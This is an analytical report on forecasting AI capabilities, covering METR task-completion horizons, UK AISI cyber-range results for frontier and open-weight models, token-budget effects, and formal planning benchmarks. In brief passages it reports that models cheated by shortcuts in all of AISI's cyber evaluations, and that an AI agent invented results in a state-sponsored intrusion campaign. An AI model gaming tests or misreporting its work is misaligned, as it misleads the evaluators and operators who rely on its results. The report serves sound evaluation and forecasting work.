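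A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, not someone who already knows the project. A large job isn't necessarily a long task, since METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the search for vulnerabilities in source code may be like this, because many copies of a model can each take a piece.

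### Half-lives and how much warning they give

METR's logistic curve is a convenient shape with no theory of failure behind it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simpler curve fitted the 2025 data about as well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and its 50 per cent horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

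Under the half-life model, the length of task an agent can finish falls sharply as the required success rate rises. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent one, the 90 per cent horizon a seventh, and the 99 per cent horizon a seventieth. An agent with a 27-hour half-life would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is just under two years. A model may therefore show that it can do a task long before it is reliable enough for an operation that allows only one attempt.

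The choice between the two curves matters a good deal for warning. The table follows a task of fixed length while the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, using a slope of 1 for the logistic curve:

| Months before or after the horizon reaches the task's length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| −10.8 | 0.4% | 11% |
| −7.2 | 6% | 20% |
| −3.6 | 25% | 33% |
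| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +3.6 | 71% | 67% |
| +7.2 | 84% | 80% |

If the failure rate is constant, an evaluator who ran the task a few times would probably see no success until about seven months before the model has even odds of finishing it. On the logistic curve, the evaluator would see signs of success well over a year before that point.

Later evidence has favoured a curve with a longer tail, closer to the logistic one. Ruiqi Zhao quotes Ord's conclusion from 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. But the curve can't establish that the rate falls within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half of a test's tasks gave an agent a half-life of one hour and the other half gave it a half-life of eight hours, the agent would complete 71 per cent of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to that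 result predicts 6 per cent for eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 25 per cent, nearly all of them of the easier kind. The failure rate would seem to fall during a task, even though it is constant for each one. Ruiqi Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise within a task, while a slope of exactly 1 rules out only a falling rate. METR's 80 per cent horizons, which Kwa and colleagues put at four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, imply slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

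Repeated runs of the same task show that tasks vary a great deal in difficulty. If every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, a model would always succeed or always fail in about 60 per cent of the sets of runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83 per cent. Of the tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

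This makes it harder to forecast when a model will master a particular task. An average success rate of 11 per cent may mean that a model already does one task in nine reliably and cannot do the others at all, so the success rate on the task an analyst is worried about could stay at zero until shortly before a model masters it. It also limits the value of repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. But if attempts always succeed against a third of targets, never succeed against another third and succeed half the time against the rest, three attempts are enough for only about 62 per cent of targets, and more attempts cannot raise that above two-thirds.

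### The record since March 2025

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 late that year and about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it began building harder ones. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If task length depends on the error rate as in the simple model, this pace implies that the error rate falls about tenfold every year.

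Estimates of the doubling time have changed several times. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and obtained 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. November's figure is equivalent to about 110 days, so January's 89-day estimate was too fast, or at least did not carry over to the new tasks.

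An analyst who started from Opus 4.5 and extended these three January trends by a year would have predicted 19, 37 or 92 hours for late 2026. The November result lies between the first two. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the starting year, even when the trend is smooth.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts its author's forecast for the end of 2026, which had a median time horizon of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 came so early in the year that the forecast already looked too low. Nine months later, METR's new tasks gave 27 hours. The published horizons don't show whether progress slowed or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same nominal length.

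### How much of the exponential comes from the measure

Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Since a scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump, METR's measure might also make some other pattern look like a smooth exponential.

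In one sense it does. METR's formula can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

so each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, $\beta \ln 2$, to the log-odds of success on every task. With a slope of 1, the odds double. The statement that horizons grow exponentially is therefore equivalent, within this model, to the statement that log-odds rise in a straight line. The growth looks explosive in hours and unremarkable in log-odds. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis.

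The conversion to hours also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest gain in ability should lengthen the horizon sharply in the 2-to-30-minute range, but METR's straight-line assumption hides this jump. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises unusually steeply, for tasks of several days or weeks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

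No choice of axis guarantees a straight line, though, because the plot would have bent if ability had stalled or sped up. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The evidence against linear growth is stronger than the evidence against hyperbolic growth, since a hyperbola differs little from an exponential until late in its course. The shorter doubling times since then could be an early sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but a single change of pace would also explain them. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but it cautions that the speed-up may be confined to areas where software can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics.

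Which tasks are included affects the estimated horizon more than which curve is fitted. Barry writes in a METR research note (2026) that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, so estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on a handful of machine-learning problems. When METR enlarged the suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 per cent, which steepened the trend.

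Long tasks are the weakest part of the older suite. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. Barry expects the longest estimates to be too high on average, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. Barry suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30 per cent, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

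Errors of this size have a limited effect on forecast dates. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, a shift of that size changes the date at which a model reaches a given task length by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would bend the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers.

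Extending the trend to other kinds of work is much riskier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At the current pace, a skill with a horizon a hundred times shorter would lag by two years, even if it improved equally fast. For some work, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video tasks and on a broad range of office work.

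Recent data from inside AI companies suggest that the pace may differ too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures for real work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' general capability scores. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

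Part of the gap may come from the 80 per cent standard. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. If 15 per cent of the work employees assign were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. In Ord's half-life model, that alone would shorten the 80 per cent horizon by a factor of almost four. But a constant share of impossible tasks would not slow the horizon's growth, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based projection. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, a forecaster who applies METR's doubling time to ordinary work will overestimate the horizon by more each year.

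## Cyber skills

Cyber is the best measured of the three skills, largely because software can check whether an attack on a test system worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has tracked cyber skills since 2023. By February 2026, AISI had a smooth measure of progress and a long enough record to fit a trend, but new models exceeded that trend within two months.

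### AISI's time horizons

AISI maintains a set of narrow exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. From the models' success rates it calculates a time horizon, much as METR does for software, but at 80 per cent success. Every model gets the same simple tools and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The token limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what they can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

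In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. METR's software results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over much the same period. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April, and both far exceeded either trend. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

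AISI had checked whether the February figure depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range shows how well the line fitted existing models. An analyst who took it as the margin of error for the next model would have been badly overconfident, and AISI warned that its curve was "not a future prediction".

### A back-test

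How wrong would a forecast have been? Suppose an analyst wanted to know when models would manage tasks that take an expert eight hours, and started from Sonnet 4.5. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{480\ \text{minutes}}{16\ \text{minutes}} = \log_2 30 \approx 4.9$$

At 8 months per doubling, this would take 39 months, until about the end of 2028. At 4.7 months, it would take 23 months, until the summer of 2027. In fact, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

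The real error may be smaller. The test had only six tasks, and AISI has few human timings for them. Both models also scored at or near the maximum, so their results can't show where their reliability would start to fall. A model that solves six long tasks may still have a horizon under eight hours, because a curve fitted to the whole set also counts failures on shorter tasks. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, put the best models' horizon at only about two hours with the same token limit.

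The starting point is also doubtful, because the doubling times describe the frontier and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows Sonnet 4.5 below the cyber frontier of its day. The table repeats the calculation with an invented starting horizon, twice as long, and with the two-hour end point.

| Starting horizon, September 2025 | Horizon to reach | Doublings | Forecast at 8 months | Forecast at 4.7 months | Actual |
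|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 8 hours | 4.9 | 39 months | 23 months | About 7 months |
| 32 minutes | 8 hours | 3.9 | 31 months | 18 months | About 7 months |
| 16 minutes | 2 hours | 2.9 | 23 months | 14 months | About 7 months |
| 32 minutes | 2 hours | 1.9 | 15 months | 9 months | About 7 months |

Every forecast is too slow, by between two months and more than two and a half years. The slower trend is far off in every row. The faster trend comes close in the last row, but that estimate only became available in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

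A second back-test shows how comparing results from different studies can mislead. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls finding in June 2025 that the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes at 50 per cent success, doubling about every 5 months. The research firm Lyptus found a horizon of about three hours for two models released in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is again a thirtyfold rise, and it took eight months instead of the two years implied by Peters's doubling time. But Lyptus also found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and on that trend the best models of June 2025 would already have had a horizon of a little over an hour. Most of the apparent rise must therefore come from differences between the two studies. AISI's back-test is more trustworthy because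 it stays within one set of tasks.

A time horizon is already the kind of continuous score that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, but the forecast still failed because the rate of improvement changed. Chance in a single training run is an unlikely explanation, since two companies' models beat the trend in the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills increasingly come as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, an analyst might have made a better forecast by tracking those gains.

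### Steps reached and attacks completed

AISI also builds cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of a single exercise. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Evaluators can score it by the average number of steps a model completes or by how often the model finishes the attack.

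AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The skill appeared in April 2026 if only finished attacks count, but the number of steps completed had already been rising. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on a simulated attack of this kind. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months before, yet no public model had finished. An analyst would have expected a complete attack before long from the rise in steps, but not from the completion counts, which were all zero.

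The completion rate soon doubled. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a copy of the same model saved later in its development, and it finished 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the success rate per step is the 32nd root of the completion rate:

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963, \qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

A gain of two percentage points per step is enough to double the number of completed attacks. Even that gain is uncertain with so few attempts. If both checkpoints finished 45 per cent of attempts on average, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of such comparisons.

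The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Failure at any one stage of a long task can produce a score of zero. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure on this range doesn't show that it lacked industrial skills.

AISI concludes that ability can change a lot without a new model release. This complicates forecasts that measure progress by release, and evaluations that test one checkpoint while the developer continues training.

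Are the steps really independent? If a model fails with the same probability at every step and stops at its first failure, the average number of steps it completes should be

$$\bar{k} = \sum_{j=1}^{32} p^{\,j} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

The completion rate gives $p$, so readers can check the two scores against each other. The table includes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The model's average comes from a joint British and American assessment that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published, and its completion rate comes from Woodward and Rogoyski.

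| Model | Attacks completed | Average steps predicted | Average steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 in 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Strongest closed models, July 2026 | 6 or 7 in 10 | 25 to 27 | 28.5 |

In all three cases, the models got further than a constant failure rate predicts. With ten attempts per model, any one of these gaps could be luck, but together they suggest that failures come late in the attack, probably at a few hard steps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential path, so one hard step can block everything after it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for instance, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long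 plan.

The average number of steps completed is thus a good early warning but a poor measure of how much a model has improved. Moving from step 10 to step 16 may take much less improvement than moving from step 16 to step 17, and an analyst can't know which steps are hard until some model has passed them.

Tests of exploit writing show the same contrast. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in one piece of browser software, and the best earlier open-weight model scored 24 per cent. A score of 32 per cent does not mean that Kimi K3 was a third of the way to a working attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41, whereas the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

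### What a larger token budget reveals

A model's score also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the study's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

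Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI found that the number of tokens required grows with the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so doubling a task's length multiplies the number of tokens by 1.6 to 2. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million token limit of the narrow exercises, AISI would have recorded no completed attacks for Mythos Preview either, so the skill would still have seemed absent.

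By that relationship, an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task, so it is surprising that Mythos Preview solved eight-hour tasks within 2.5 million. Either it needs far fewer tokens than earlier models for the same work, or the time estimates for those six tasks are too high. If the estimates are too high, the error in the back-test would be smaller.

The token budget affects the trend as well as individual scores, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the frontier's from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Applying that difference to a doubling time of 4.7 months would shorten it to 2.9 months, though AISI fitted the 4.7-month trend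 and the 60 per cent difference over different periods.

Unlike the scoring rules that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, a token limit can make fast progress look slow. The score rises sharply only once a model uses few enough tokens to stay within the limit.

The token limit that suits an evaluator has little to do with what a state would spend. In the March study, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around 10 dollars, and the most expensive cost less than 60. An attempt at "The Last Ones" with 100 million tokens cost roughly 85 dollars with Opus 4.6. A thousand such attempts would cost about 85,000 dollars, a very small sum for an intelligence service.

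A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill when extra tokens no longer raise the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on the narrow exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", by contrast, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, which is fairly good evidence of a missing skill, at least with the tools it had. The newer Mythos checkpoint also levelled off, but at a score near the top.

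The same study separated three kinds of progress. On the narrow exercises, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, succeeded more reliably on tasks they could solve, and used fewer tokens. The first two gains were largest on harder exercises. An average over the whole set combines all three gains and hides declines on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set. A forecast of the average can be right even when a forecast for one kind of exploit is too high or too low.

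### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI's most striking result since May, dated 1 December 2026, is on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all their completed runs (11 and 12 respectively), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

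This looks like an emergent ability in its purest form. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on other tests, including a set called FrontierCyber that uses real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a less dramatic picture:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
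| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, whole attack workflows | 27% | 59% |

The success rate doubled on the medium challenges and did not change on the elite ones, so an analyst's conclusion would depend on which set they used. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels are a weak guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

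A range is a single task, and Nguyen and Fithian's work on METR's data showed that models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently. A moderate improvement can therefore take a model from failing on a particular network to succeeding nearly every time. Sol may have been close to succeeding. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

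The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is some evidence of a new ability, but I give it less weight because the earlier ranges had planted routes, which gave models less reason to do research.

 The older results can't show whether previous models would have done the same on a network without such routes.

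However the result is best described, AISI did not predict it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, who said the institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected it to last much longer. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. The NCSC titled its own reaction *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

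The only warning came from testing the model before release. OpenAI's highest capability threshold for cyber, "Critical", covers models that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-secured targets when given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. The August statement gave defenders some months of notice, but only once the model existed.

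Both Astra models score 100 per cent, so the success rate can no longer distinguish them, but cost and time still can. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. Cost and time are more useful measures for an analyst who wants a trend that continues after a test is solved.

### How far open-weight models trail

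The best closed models run on their developers' computers, where the developers can monitor users and cut them off, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones therefore gives forecasters another way to estimate when a rival or a criminal group will have the abilities that closed models have now.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the narrow exercises, but on the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a lag near the top of AISI's 4-to-7-month range.

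AISI cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had partly done so by finishing "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first finished it. Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest closed models on average, so the lag for a first success can be much shorter than the lag for reliable success.

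A developer might try to limit a model's cyber skills by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. If these skills are increasingly a by-product of general ability, as AISI believes, this may remove only part of them, so an analyst shouldn't infer weak cyber skills from a developer's decision not to teach them. Once the weights are public, others can also try to train the missing skills back in. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

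AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate does not depend on doubling times, but it does assume that open-weight developers can match this jump as quickly as they matched smaller ones.

### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models network access at the start. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching and responding. Thesis9 adds that a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, and that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability, but the results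 don't reflect what the public can use.

Cheating is another source of error, and it inflates scores. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut in the test is scored as successful, but it might not succeed on a real network.

There is little evidence from defended networks, and the two observations described here predate Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign detected in September 2025 in which a state-sponsored group had an AI agent do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. Few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's output because it invented results. In March 2026, the NCSC found that attacks by the models then available were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

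In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that assessments now probably need active defenders. Adding defenders makes tests much more complex and expensive, and the results then depend on how good the defenders are.

Defenders could matter a great deal in long attacks, because each step gives them another chance to intervene. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60 per cent of the time on an undefended network. If there is a 3 per cent chance at each step that someone notices and stops the attack, its success rate falls to 23 per cent. If a later model halves that risk, the rate rises to 37 per cent, even though its success rate on the undefended network is still 60 per cent.

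## Planning skills

"Planning" can mean finding a valid sequence of actions in a formally described problem, drafting courses of action for a military staff, or choosing well against an opponent. Within a few years, language models have gone from failing nearly all hard tests of formal planning to matching specialised software. Nobody has a comparable record for staff work or contests with an opponent, so analysts have no trend to extrapolate for either.

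### How a checker scores a plan

A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which change the state. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it.

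Researchers usually check plans with a program called VAL. It starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of each action, applies the effects, and compares the final state with the goal. For a plan with actions $a_1$ to $a_n$ that pass through states $s_0$ to $s_n$, the score is

$$V = \mathbf{1}[s_n \text{ meets the goal}] \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{the preconditions of } a_i \text{ hold in } s_{i-1}]$$

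where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. One impossible action makes the whole score zero. There is a good reason for this, because every later action depends on the state that the earlier ones left behind.

The scoring rule resembles exact match but accepts any plan that works. In an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan passed even though it took six actions and four would have been enough.

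A failed plan can still receive partial credit. VAL also identifies the first action that fails, according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), and *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) counts how many actions in a plan can be carried out. But these measures can mislead, because a plan can run for 19 steps without heading toward the goal, or fail at step one because of an easily fixed slip.

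### From near-failure to parity with specialised planners

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8 per cent of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent. By September 2024, the best conventional model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6 per cent. On a disguised version of the test, which replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words, no conventional model reached 5 per cent. Within about a week of the release of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

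*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced a much harder test of 360 new problems in eight domains, including logistics and coordinating planetary rovers. Some problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt per problem. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

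| Planner | Reasoning model? | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planning program tested | – | 234 | 234 |

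Models can also manage longer plans than before. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 produced no correct plan longer than 8 actions. Of 110 problems that needed 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6 per cent, mostly those that needed fewer than 28. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 48 problems in which it had to unstack progressively taller towers to reach a block. They also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs.

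| Actions needed | Solved as blocks | Solved as graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 275 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 301 to 619 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 665 or more | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The drop is steeper than a constant error rate per action would produce. At the error rate that fits the middle row, the model should have solved at least six of the longest block problems. Bohnet and colleagues found that the model used about 47 reasoning tokens per action when it succeeded, and that its failures clustered near the highest number of tokens it ever generated. They suspect the cause is a limit on how much the model can write, which a developer could raise.

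Fitting a trend to the lengths 8, 28 and 619 would be a mistake, because 600 actions that repeat one routine, as in digging out a block, may be easier than 30 that interact. When Bohnet and colleagues interleaved the goals so that the model had to alternate between towers, it still solved 18 of 50 problems but usually took more actions than necessary.

Armed forces also didn't need language models for problems like these, since Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 PlanBench problems in about a quarter of a second each. Language models can do better on larger problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard Blocksworld problems under a five-minute limit, while Fast Downward solved 13. But someone has to write the problem in formal notation before a conventional planner can solve it, and a staff may find language models most useful for that step.

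### What changed with reasoning models

All-or-nothing scoring made the change at o1-preview look bigger, but it can't be the whole explanation. If each action has the same independent chance of being right, going from 62.6 to 97.8 per cent requires the error rate per action to fall by a factor of

$$\frac{\ln 0.626}{\ln 0.978} \approx 21$$

whatever the length of the plan. Any scoring rule that was sensitive to errors would have registered that. The same assumption fails on longer problems, though. If the short plans averaged eight actions, o1-preview should have solved about 92 per cent of problems that needed 30, roughly four times its actual score on the longer set. Each step was evidently harder in the larger problems.

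*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct check. Models had to commit in advance to a complete plan for gathering materials, making equipment and defeating a monster in a game. The 180 tasks ranged from about 40 to more than 600 actions. The researchers recorded both whether each plan succeeded and how much of the necessary work it completed, and they ran some models with and without reasoning.

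| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Progress score without reasoning | Progress score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 3.9% | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.7% | 10.0% | 21.9 | 44.8 |
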